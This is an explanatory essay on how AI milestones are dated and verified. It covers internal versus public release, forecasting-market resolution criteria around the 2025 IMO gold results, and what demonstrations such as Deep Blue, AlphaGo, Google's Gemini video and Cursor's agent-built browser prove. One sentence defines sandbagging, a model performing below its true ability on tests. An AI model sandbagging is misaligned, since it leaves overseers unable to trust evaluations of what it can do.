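# Public revelation as the test of an AI milestone: demonstrations, papers and verifiable evidence

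## What does it mean to reveal an AI capability publicly?

An AI milestone is the first time an AI system does something people had singled out as significant, such as beating the best human players at Go or proving a long-standing conjecture. Forecasts, bets, contracts and news reports about milestones all need a date, and they mostly use the day the public learned of the system, though it may well have had the ability for some time before that.

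*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because a chess program that wins with an hour for each move may lose with a second for each move. A capability claim is therefore a statement that a particular AI system can do a particular thing under stated conditions. Public revelation is the first time anyone describes a system and its capability to the general public, whether or not the public can use the system.

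### Five events, five dates

The sentence "AI can now do this" conflates five events: an AI gains the capability, its developer discovers it, the developer announces it, outsiders verify it, and the public gets access to it. These events can happen far apart in time.

Suppose a company called Harrow trains a language model that can transcribe damaged Ottoman court registers as accurately as a specialist in old handwriting. Training ends on 3 March. The model has the ability from that day, but Harrow built it to write software and nobody there has tried it on a manuscript. On 20 May an employee uploads a page, and the company learns of the ability that day. Harrow first announces it on 9 September, in a blog post with sample pages. Archivists at two universities then run the model on unpublished registers and confirm the result on 14 November. Harrow releases the model to the public on 2 February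 of the following year.

The same technology can win or lose a bet depending on which of these events counts as the milestone. Someone who bet in January that AI would manage this by the end of June would win if the capability only had to exist or be known to Harrow, but would lose if the bet required the announcement, the archivists' check or public access. With a deadline at the end of December, they would lose only if the bet required public access.

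A capability must exist before a company can truthfully announce it, but much of the remaining order can vary. If Harrow had released the model in April, a user might have discovered the capability before the company did. If it had let the archivists in during August, verification would have come before the announcement. A company can also announce a capability that its system lacks, in which case only the announcement can be dated.

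Even existence is less of an event than it looks. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities from one model to another, counts a capability as present when the model's average score stays significantly above a baseline:

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

Here M is the model, q a question from some range of questions, p a prompt from some range of prompts, m the score and τ the baseline. The score must also hold when the question and the prompt are slightly reworded. Someone has to choose the questions, prompts and baseline, and the date can depend on those choices. Harrow's model may qualify in March if the archivists require 90% of the characters to be right, but if they require 99%, perhaps only a later version will.

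*The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities, which the right prompt or some steering can draw out of a model, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through more training. Harrow's model had a latent ability from March to May. A developer can miss such an ability because nobody looked for it, or because the model performs below its true level on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

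### Who can use the model

Release means making a trained model available for people outside the company to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (used on a site the developer runs), available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A restricted release gives access to chosen organisations but not to the general public.

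An internal model is one that the company uses itself and does not offer to outsiders, though *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal study, quotes a definition that allows a few external experts to have access. The study also notes that some internal models reach the public later and others never do. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were apparently all in use inside their companies before release, so it is ordinary for a model to exist before the public can use it.

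A system card is the report in which a developer describes a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. It usually accompanies a release, but need not. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what to disclose about the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of internal models, and suggests system cards as one place to do it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, used to compare AI systems. Benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

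Revealing a capability is different from releasing the model that has it. Harrow's blog post revealed a model that outsiders could not use. A quiet release in April would have given the public a model whose skill with manuscripts no one had described.

### What a capability claim contains

A reader of Harrow's blog post who wonders whether to believe it has five different things to check.

- The result is genuine. The transcriptions match what the scribes wrote. A proof with a gap in it fails here, and so does a reported software flaw that turns out not to exist.

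- The named system produced it. Perhaps a larger model did the reading, or an ordinary handwriting-recognition program did most of it. "System" also covers more than the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count prompts and retrieval databases as part of an AI system because these strongly influence what it can do. The same goes for the harness, the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, memory and instructions. Stix and colleagues add that the version inside a company may have different safeguards and permissions from the version that customers get, so a result from the internal version may not carry over to the public one.

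- The conditions were as stated. This takes in human help, the number of attempts and the cost of the computing. Attempts matter more than one might guess. A system that succeeds in 2% of independent tries has about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries (1 − 0.98^100). A company that publishes only the success has published something true, but its audience will imagine a far stronger system.

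- Others can repeat it. Here it matters what sort of claim is at stake. "This model can read Ottoman registers" describes a standing ability, and one good page does little to support it. "This model proved that theorem" describes a single event, and the theorem stays proved even if the model never manages anything like it again.

- The system did not copy it, either from its training data or from other people's work. If a scholar's edition of the same registers was in the training data, the model may have recalled the text without reading the page. With benchmarks the problem has a name, data contamination: a model trains on the test questions and its score comes out too high.

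These parts can fail separately. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a machine-checked proof from an internal model. The proof was correct, but KSL reported that the company could not rule out that data from two rival researchers' use of its products had helped improve its models.

Each kind of evidence supports only some parts of a claim. A historian who has only the page and the transcription can determine whether the result is genuine, but not how many attempts it took. A visitor who watches the model at work in Harrow's office sees one run, under conditions that Harrow chose. A benchmark score averages over many tasks and so gives some evidence of repeatability, though contamination may have inflated it. A system card can describe the conditions in full, but readers have to trust the company's account of them.

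How much a claim's unanswered questions matter depends on how someone wants to use the claim. A mathematician who wants to build on a theorem needs the proof to be right and can ignore the computing cost. A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving cares a great deal about that cost, which system did the work and how much of it came from people.

### Why the date of revelation became the usual one

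A bet or forecast needs a date that people on both sides can accept. The forecasting site Metaculus states the general requirement in its *FAQ*: everyone should understand, beforehand and afterward, which outcomes count. The date on which a capability first existed inside a company meets this requirement poorly. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and acknowledge a significant gap in what outsiders know about how companies use AI internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) similarly observes that governments generally lack basic visibility into internal use, whereas a system on the market comes under public scrutiny.

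The date on which the developer found out is no better, because only the developer has the records, and a company competing for credit has a reason to prefer an early date.

Public access is easy to date, but it may never happen. Stix and colleagues think it likely that companies will use a growing number of systems only internally, possibly without ever releasing them, partly because secrecy helps against competitors. A test that required public access would miss a milestone reached by such a system, even if the company had described the achievement in detail and outsiders had confirmed it.

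Verification is desirable but hard to date, because it tends to be spread over weeks or months, different people check different parts of the claim, and no clear event marks the end. A workable compromise is to require verification but date the milestone from the public revelation. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting question copied from Metaculus, does roughly this, using the date of the first public description of a system that judges later find good enough.

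The drawback of this compromise is that the developer largely controls the revelation date. Harrow could have published in May, or waited until a rival was about to publish. A true claim shows only that the system had the ability by the date it was revealed, and it may have had it long before. This matters little for a bet whose terms everyone read in advance, but it can mislead someone who infers the pace of progress from revelation dates, because a change in how long companies wait before revealing a capability will look like a change in the technology.

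Scientists were making private results public, and arguing about what that required, long before computers existed. In the late 1650s and the 1660s, Robert Boyle experimented with an air pump, a machine that drew the air out of a glass globe. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) book on Boyle's dispute with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, describes Boyle's rule that an experience only one man had witnessed was not enough to make a matter of fact.

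Boyle therefore needed more witnesses, and Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, describes three ways he sought them. Early trials took place before an audience in the Royal Society's rooms, and Boyle's collaborator Robert Hooke drew up a procedure for some of those present to sign the record. Boyle also published his methods so that others could repeat the experiments. Finally, he wrote at great length and included engravings of the actual machine, so that readers could picture the experiments and judge them without having been there. Shapin calls this third method "virtual witnessing" and considers it by far the most important.

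Attempts to repeat Boyle's air-pump experiments mostly failed. Shapin could trace fewer than ten pumps in the decade after the invention, and Boyle complained that in five or six years he had heard of only one or two that others had got working. Most people who accepted the results must have relied on a written report and the standing of the witnesses, roughly as readers of a system card for an internal model do. Boyle, however, wanted other people to build the pump. He also held that a faithful reporter should not conceal failures, including leaks, and Shapin explains that such admissions assured readers that the author was not suppressing inconvenient evidence. An equivalent capability claim would report the number of failed attempts alongside the successful one.

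## How do forecasts and bets decide that a milestone has been reached?

A forecasting question "resolves" when someone settles it using written rules called resolution criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power by a certain date. The criteria counted a leader "prevented from fulfilling his duties" as out of power, and the columnist wonders whether being stuck in a lift for half an hour would qualify. Sites settle thousands of markets a month, so a few will probably depend on similar edge cases.

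People who write forecasting questions about AI also have to decide whether a milestone is reached when a system exists, is discovered, is announced, is verified or becomes available to the public, and some do so without noticing.

### The Metaculus question on general AI

More than 1,400 people have forecast Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The criteria, as reproduced on Manifold, define a general AI system by four tests. A single system must be able to:

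- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try hard to tell it from a human;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions, given suitable robotic parts;
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer to each.

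The system has to be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress on the car, so a bundle of four specialised programs does not qualify.

The question resolves by whichever of three routes comes first. One is a direct demonstration of a system that meets all four criteria. The wording is slightly inconsistent, because the system must "reliably" pass the Turing test but a single well-designed demonstration is enough, as it is for the car. A system that usually fails at both could therefore qualify on a good day, so a demonstration of this kind is decent evidence that the result is genuine but weak evidence that anyone could repeat it. A system that has passed only three of the tests in public could not qualify by this route, nor could one that its owner never shows to anybody.

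A confident, credible statement by the developers that an existing system can satisfy the criteria would also settle the question. The system need not have taken the tests or been shown to outsiders, so an internal model could qualify. Plans, hedged claims and leaks to journalists don't count. A company's declaration that it had reached general intelligence would not clearly count either if it didn't refer to the four tests. Under this rule, the public may have only the developers' word that the system can pass the tests, and the criteria don't specify who judges whether that word is credible.

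The last route is a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses in good faith. The committee can recognise a system that plainly qualifies even if nobody has run these exact tests. That situation seems quite likely, since few companies will run tests such as building a toy Ferrari just to settle a forecasting question. But the outcome then depends on three people's judgement. On a literal reading, the committee also cannot overrule a developer's statement, because the question resolves by whichever route is met first.

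Under all three routes, the question resolves to the first date on which someone publicly described the system and its capabilities in a talk, press release, paper or other report open to the general public. If a company describes its system at a conference on 4 April and the committee votes the following January, the answer is 4 April. A slow committee therefore cannot shift the date. The rule is less clear if the company describes the system's language skills in April and its robotics in August. August looks like the better reading, because the rule refers to the system "and its capabilities", but a forecaster who bet on April could dispute it.

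### Two gold scores in July 2025

Nobody has had to apply those rules to a system that everyone accepts as general, but forecasters applied several other sets of rules to a well-documented event at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

The IMO is a yearly competition for pre-university students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth seven points each. About 8% of them win gold. In 2025 the gold threshold was 35 points out of 42, the equivalent of five perfect solutions.

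On Saturday 19 July the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had scored exactly 35. Willison (2025) quoted the announcement the same day in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Wei said the model worked from the official problem statements, under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and finalized scores only when they all agreed. Wei posted the proofs online and wrote that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months.

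Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported the same score on the same five problems, also within the time limit, for a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The team had given the model high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints about IMO questions. The IMO's own coordinators marked the answers by the criteria they used for students, and Google DeepMind published the answers too. It promised access first to trusted testers and then to subscribers of its Google AI Ultra plan. By 17 September those subscribers could use a lightweight version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, according to Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, but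 this is not the model that took the exam.

The marking mattered because losing one point would have put either company below the gold-medal cutoff. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, the coordinator vEnhance (2025) explains that coordinators write a marking scheme for each problem before they see any scripts, then agree the scores with each country's team leader. The 2025 scheme was harsh. vEnhance also believes that the schemes are supposed to stay internal, in which case the three medallists who marked OpenAI's answers presumably did so without one.

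OpenAI's proofs were also hard to read. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that a clean, standard proof is quick to grade, while a messy one forces coordinators to decide how large each gap is and how many points to deduct. One reader quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) found an OpenAI proof "impenetrable" and Google's proof for the same problem good. The article still mostly accepts OpenAI's score of 35, arguing that the proofs were public and someone would have spotted a mistake serious enough to lose points by then. This seems right to me, because publishing the proofs let any competent mathematician challenge the marks.

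The IMO's graders established that Google DeepMind's submitted answers were complete and correct, but not how the company had produced them. Luong and Lockhart add that the IMO's review did not extend to validating Google's system, processes or model. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the organisation could not validate how much computing the models used, whether humans had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Copying was unlikely for both companies because the problems were new, but outsiders had only each company's account of its system, the conditions and whether the results were repeatable.

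The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that changing the conditions could let a team that might miss bronze under normal rules reliably reach gold, even though the students still wrote every solution. The team leader might give them several days for each question, reword the problems, let all six students work together, submit only the best of their answers, or quietly withdraw the team if nobody does well. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the competition.

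The timing of OpenAI's announcement was also disputed. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, said that companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed on 16 July to announce nothing before 28 July. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) includes Samin's report that, according to a coordinator, the jury and coordinators generally considered OpenAI's early announcement "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had consulted an IMO board member, who asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company had not announced its result on the Friday out of respect for the board's original request, and had since received permission to publish. Under a rule like the Metaculus one, the milestone would date from OpenAI's Saturday post, even if Google DeepMind, which waited for official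 marks, had its result first.

### The same scores under different rules

The best-known bet on the subject began as an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces their forecasts from February 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

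Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation, not money. Yudkowsky had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano had given it 8%, so after an AI won, an observer who had trusted them equally should favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the same observer should have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1.

Christiano later said that a credible public announcement would count if it reported that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. The AI did not have to be publicly available. Christiano expected any company that attempted the problems to grade its own answers, and was willing to accept a defensible verdict. The July announcements fit these terms. However, Christiano also ruled out making a hundred full-length attempts and reporting the one that worked, and outsiders could not check how many attempts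 either company had made.

Yudkowsky won on the terms of the gold-medal forecast. But Christiano had separately put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and neither model solved it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome less than clear-cut for this reason. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) supports that reading, since it rates the five solved problems as no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth as much harder than any a system had solved. AI won gold in 2025 in good part because of that year's choice of problems.

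The Manifold market on the bet used a looser criterion. It would resolve YES if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict what the two men would say as well as what an AI would do. Traders argued for months over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano told them on Manifold that only the 2025 competition now counted. One trader stayed out, complaining that solutions appear online almost at once and that any new model would have seen them by December. When another trader asked why the sweepstakes version of the market was closed, a commenter replied that the criteria were "not really good enough" for one.

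Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* avoided most of these problems. Its creator would count a gold-level score on the 2025 problems only if reliable publications reported it by 20 August, a month after the competition. The AI had to keep to the human time limits without searching the internet or having seen the problems beforehand, but it could use any amount of computing. The month gave companies time to finalise and publish their results, while leaving little time for the solutions to leak into training data. Both announcements came within days, so these rules pointed to YES.

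Traders pointed out that a company could look at the problems, adjust its system and try again without the public ever knowing. The creator agreed, but could not think of a check that would prevent this and still allow results from closed models. The alternative, requiring an open model, would have excluded most of the companies likely to succeed.

One prediction market, with about $1 million in trades, was on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Under the rules listed on Struct, a site that tracks prediction-market trades, the market resolves YES if any AI "gets a gold medal" by that date. But the rules also require one of two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, to show that an AI has won its challenge or prize. In the last trades, a YES share cost about 0.1 cent and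 a NO share 99.9 cents.

The price makes sense because traders were betting on whether two particular organisations would recognise a winner, though it would have seemed absurd to someone who read only the first sentence. The Grand Challenge required developers to make their AI open-source before the first day of the competition, so that others could check it. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had done that, and official marks from the IMO could not make up for it. Yudkowsky had objected to the open-source rule years earlier, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could keep a real capability from counting.

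Two Metaculus questions required the large language model (LLM) to be publicly available. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* could not resolve on the July announcements, because the public could use neither model. Its forecasters' median date was 21 November 2025. An earlier question, *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, had a deadline of October 2024 and resolved NO.

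The phrase "publicly available" left much to define in a similar market, Manifold's *Will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on IMO before 2026*. Its creator accepted any model that the public could query through a website or programming interface, even if its weights could not be downloaded. In early December 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published an IMO result, the creator wrote that it would very likely count, unless the company had generated practice questions from the 2025 problems. The market price was 91%. By this standard, the milestone was reached more than four months after OpenAI's announcement.

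Stricter criteria put the milestone later still. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) remained open after both announcements, with an estimated date of August 2026. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required a model that its developer had released or described in detail before the competition, and in August 2025 it traded at 6%. Traders argued over strong answers that researchers had coaxed from an existing model with small hints on two problems and new software built around the model. One trader with a stake in the outcome argued that using unpublished software made it a different system.

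### When nobody tries

All these questions concerned a task that well-funded companies wanted to complete. A 2016 survey shows what happens when they don't. The research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any lab would.

Nobody can directly score whether an AI that can do a task exists, or could exist, so a reviewer who went through 32 of the tasks that experts had forecast counted only those an AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI would by then be able to beat humans at the video game Angry Birds. The reviewer marked it as not achieved, mostly, it seems, because no lab had seriously tried.

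The survey also asked about beating "the best human players" of StarCraft II, a strategy game, at least half the time. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players, which is enough if the phrase means professionals in general but not if it means the world champion. The reviewer first counted the task as achieved, then reversed the verdict after readers objected. This and one other change raised the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so two debatable readings cut the experts' lead over that strategy by a third.

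### What well-drafted criteria specify

Most of these disputes were foreseeable, and a question writer can settle them in advance by specifying:

- **The system and its access.** The criteria should state whether an internal model counts and, if not, whether the public needs a website, a programming interface or the weights themselves. They should also state whether a new harness makes an old model a new system.
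- **When the system had to be finished.** For Christiano, "built before the IMO" meant that the software existed, the computers existed, and someone had already chosen which version would make the attempt.
- **The conditions.** These include time, tools, internet access, human hints and the number of attempts. A system may reasonably write many drafts and choose one itself, but a company that picks the winner after seeing the marks is doing something else.
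- **The evidence.** Someone has to mark the result, and the criteria should state whether the developer's own graders are enough.
- **What to assume when information is missing.** If a company did not disclose its running time and would not clarify it, and the design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, Christiano would assume that it had broken the time limit. Christiano gave companies the benefit of the doubt on later adjustments only if they made the attempt within a week of the competition.
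- **The date.** A deadline can apply to the achievement, the announcement or the confirmation, and the answer may differ for each.
- **The judge.** In *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the two parties dropped Metaculus's open-source condition and named a third person to decide if they disagreed.

Resolution criteria can be too detailed. The creator of Manifold's public-access market kept the requirements short for fear that nobody would run the exact test if it were specified more precisely. The market allowed nine hours for all six problems together, although a commenter pointed out that this was slightly easier than two separate sessions. The Metaculus question on general AI addresses the same risk by accepting a "sufficiently similar" demonstration and allowing a committee to decide if necessary. A writer who wants a question to resolve usually has to leave some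 of the decision to a judge, and forecasters need to know who that judge is before they bet.

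## What does a demonstration show?

A demonstration shows a system at work, live or recorded, to people who did not build it. Many milestone questions accept one as proof, and a single good one is enough for the Metaculus question on general AI. If nobody faked it, a demonstration proves that the system did the task once. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system can do it, because the audience rarely knows how many attempts came before.

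### The arithmetic of success

Even a weak system will usually succeed at least once if it gets enough tries. With a 5% success rate, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries (1 − 0.95^50). A viewer who saw only a clip of that success and assumed it was typical would overestimate the system's success rate about twentyfold.

A run of successes with nothing left out is better evidence, though it still leaves a surprising amount of room for failure. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect and they want to know how common it could still be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value that brings this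 chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 14%, so a dishwashing robot that got through 20 plates in front of an audience might still drop one plate in seven. The bound is 95% after a single success, and getting it below 1% would take 299 successes in a row.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the tasks people care about. Twenty runs without a failure in a kitchen the developers know well are poor evidence about performance in other kitchens, regardless of the formula's result.

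### How much should a demonstration change someone's mind?

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterward.

Suppose Harrow, the imaginary company from the first section, says its model correctly transcribes 90% of pages from damaged Ottoman registers. An archivist gives this claim a prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Harrow then invites her to a demonstration that its staff have rehearsed, using pages they picked. If the claim is true, the demonstration has perhaps a 90% chance of going well. If it is false, the chance might still be 45%, because the staff would have weeded out the pages that the model can't read. A successful demonstration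 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 4, so the archivist should give the claim a probability of 33%.

If archivists bring their own pages instead, a bad model might have only a 3% chance of doing well. The ratio is then 30, the odds become 30 to 4, and the probability rises to 88%. These inputs are invented, and people can reasonably disagree widely about the inputs for a real demonstration. Most of the disagreement will be about the chance that a bad model would have done equally well.

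Selecting among attempts raises the chance that a bad model produces a good clip. If the only alternative to a 90% model is a 5% one, and Harrow could have quietly tried 50 pages, then even the 5% model had a 92% chance of producing a good clip. The likelihood ratio is about 1.08, so the archivist's confidence in the 90% model should rise only from 20% to 21%. If Harrow had announced in advance that it would make one attempt, on a page drawn at random, the ratio would be 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a success would raise the archivist's confidence to 82%, even if the footage were identical.

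The ratio of 18 is so high only because the alternative model was so inaccurate. One success barely distinguishes a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, since the ratio is only 1.5. The archivist also cannot multiply by 2 for each of ten rehearsed clips, because a company that can find one page that works can probably find ten.

### Four demonstrations compared

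The chance that a weak system could have given the same demonstration depends largely on who chose the task, who watched and what record outsiders could inspect.

| Demonstration | Who chose the task | Who watched | What outsiders could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | Both sides agreed to a six-game match | Grandmasters, reporters and a paying audience, live | Every move, but not the machine's logs at the time |
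| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol at Go, 2016 | Both sides agreed to a five-game match | Anyone with an internet connection, live | Every move |
| Google's Gemini video, 2023 | Google | The public saw only the finished film | The film, and a blog post about how Google made it |
| Cursor's AI-written web browser, 2026 | An engineer at Cursor | The public saw only the results | The code and its history |

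IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in New York. IBM could not choose which attempts to report, because everyone knew the dates and number of games beforehand, and the machine had lost a similar match in public the year before. The moves were also public, so nobody disputed the result, though Kasparov doubted that the machine had produced all of the moves.

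Kasparov was suspicious of the second game, in which Deep Blue passed up a chance to win material and made a quieter, stronger move. He suggested that a human might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, attribute the move to the program's search, which ran for about 15 minutes instead of the usual three because it had found that the obvious choice would give Kasparov too much in return. As computer-chess researchers, they found this impressive but not suspicious.

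They were probably right, but Kasparov had asked for the log of how the machine evaluated its moves, which could have settled the matter. IBM refused, and only later published the logs on the internet. Sports Illustrated (1997) reported that Kasparov called accepting IBM's conditions, including that it could withhold the log, his biggest mistake. The log would have helped check the part of the claim that spectators couldn't. It would have been better evidence if a neutral party had held it from the start, since a company can alter its own records.

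The match had officials from the chess committee of a computing society, according to The New York Times. But IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor, so, as Schaeffer and Plaat point out, it was paying all the impartial people involved. They don't question anyone's integrity, and they note that the arrangement hadn't bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won.

The match was also too short to establish who was better. Deep Blue won two games, Kasparov won one, and they drew three. If two equal players have three decisive games, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two of them, so equal players could easily have produced this score. Schaeffer and Plaat reached a similar conclusion from the games themselves. They thought Kasparov had played better but wasted his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat other top grandmasters.

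Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games under an independent organiser. Before it, he wanted access to the logs of ten other Deep Blue games played in front of his representative. These terms would have addressed most of the gaps in the evidence. IBM refused and retired the machine. A spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on" (quoted in Keene, 1997, *Blue funk*).

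AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. It had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in a private match in October 2015, which DeepMind did not announce until January 2016. The match with Lee was more convincing because he was a much stronger opponent and because DeepMind had committed itself to five games that anyone could watch, so a defeat would have been public. Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo responded badly to one of his moves, so the public also saw a weakness in the program.

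Five games are a small sample. A player exactly as good as Lee would have won four or more of them 19% of the time. But a player with only a 10% chance of winning each game would have done so in fewer than one in 2,000 five-game matches. The match was therefore very strong evidence that AlphaGo played at the top level, but only modest evidence that it was better than Lee.

DeepMind kept playing, which IBM had declined to do. Around the new year, a stronger version of AlphaGo played fast online games against leading professionals, at first under a pseudonym, and won 60 without a loss. If the games were comparable, its loss rate against such players at that speed was at most about 5%.

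Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, gestures and plays games while a voice comments, apparently live. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video's description disclosed that Google had sped up the responses. But Google's staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, not speech or video. For the rock, paper, scissors scene, the typed prompt included a hint that it was a game.

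Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot, told a Fortune (2023) conference that the video was "completely real", because the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened parts. This defends two parts of the claim, that the outputs were genuine and that Gemini produced them. The critics were complaining about a third part, the conditions, so she and they can both be right. The conditions mattered a great deal here, because a person who picks the right frame to give Gemini has already done part of the task of following the video. Assembly, a manufacturing magazine, adds that Google edited together successful responses, and viewers could not tell from the film how many others had failed.

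Google explained how the video was made in a blog post published at the same time. It's hard to give the company much credit for this, since far more people will watch a striking video than read a technical post.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, announced on 14 January 2026 that hundreds of AI agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, writing over a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote in a post with over 6 million views that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

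Two days after Cursor announced its browser, a pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes, tried to run it. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the programmer checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly, which code must do before it can run. Cursor had published a short video and the code, but no build instructions and no version that it vouched for.

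Cursor soon added instructions. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them on 19 January and got a working browser. It displayed Google's home page and his own blog legibly, though with some misplaced icons and garbled text. He took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply put a new window around an existing browser engine. He was using a later version, so his test doesn't show that the browser would have run on the day of the announcement.

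The claims "from scratch" and "without human help" remained in dispute. Wilson Lin, the engineer responsible, answered questions about both in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Lin said that nobody could steer a run once it had started, only stop it. He had chosen a browser because it is hard to build but has detailed public specifications, and because anyone can see how well it is working. The agents had brought in some outside libraries, including one for laying out pages, which Lin conceded they should perhaps have written themselves. An agent had also switched off JavaScript, which many websites need, because the part that runs it was unfinished. The broken versions were partly deliberate. Requiring every version to compile would have slowed the agents down, so Cursor let them leave small errors for other agents to fix.

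The browser was real, but rougher and less original than a casual reader of the announcement would have thought. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm sells code analysis, so it has an interest in finding bad code. Outsiders could examine the browser this way because Cursor had published the code, but they had only Lin's word for how much people had intervened.

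Videos of robots usually give viewers much less evidence to check. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website, looked at ten videos by robot makers in October and found that five didn't state whether the robot was acting by itself. Only three, all from the company Figure, said that it was. In June 2026, the company Qualia released a video of a humanoid walking into a kitchen and washing up, with a caption promising robots that work "on the floor, not in a demo". Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake* reports that Qualia's founder admitted, when asked, that "the humanoid is not a real robot".

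### When is one success enough?

One success is enough for a milestone that is a single event, such as proving a theorem. IBM's company history page *Deep Blue* describes the machine as the first computer system to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament controls, a description that would still be true if Deep Blue had lost later matches.

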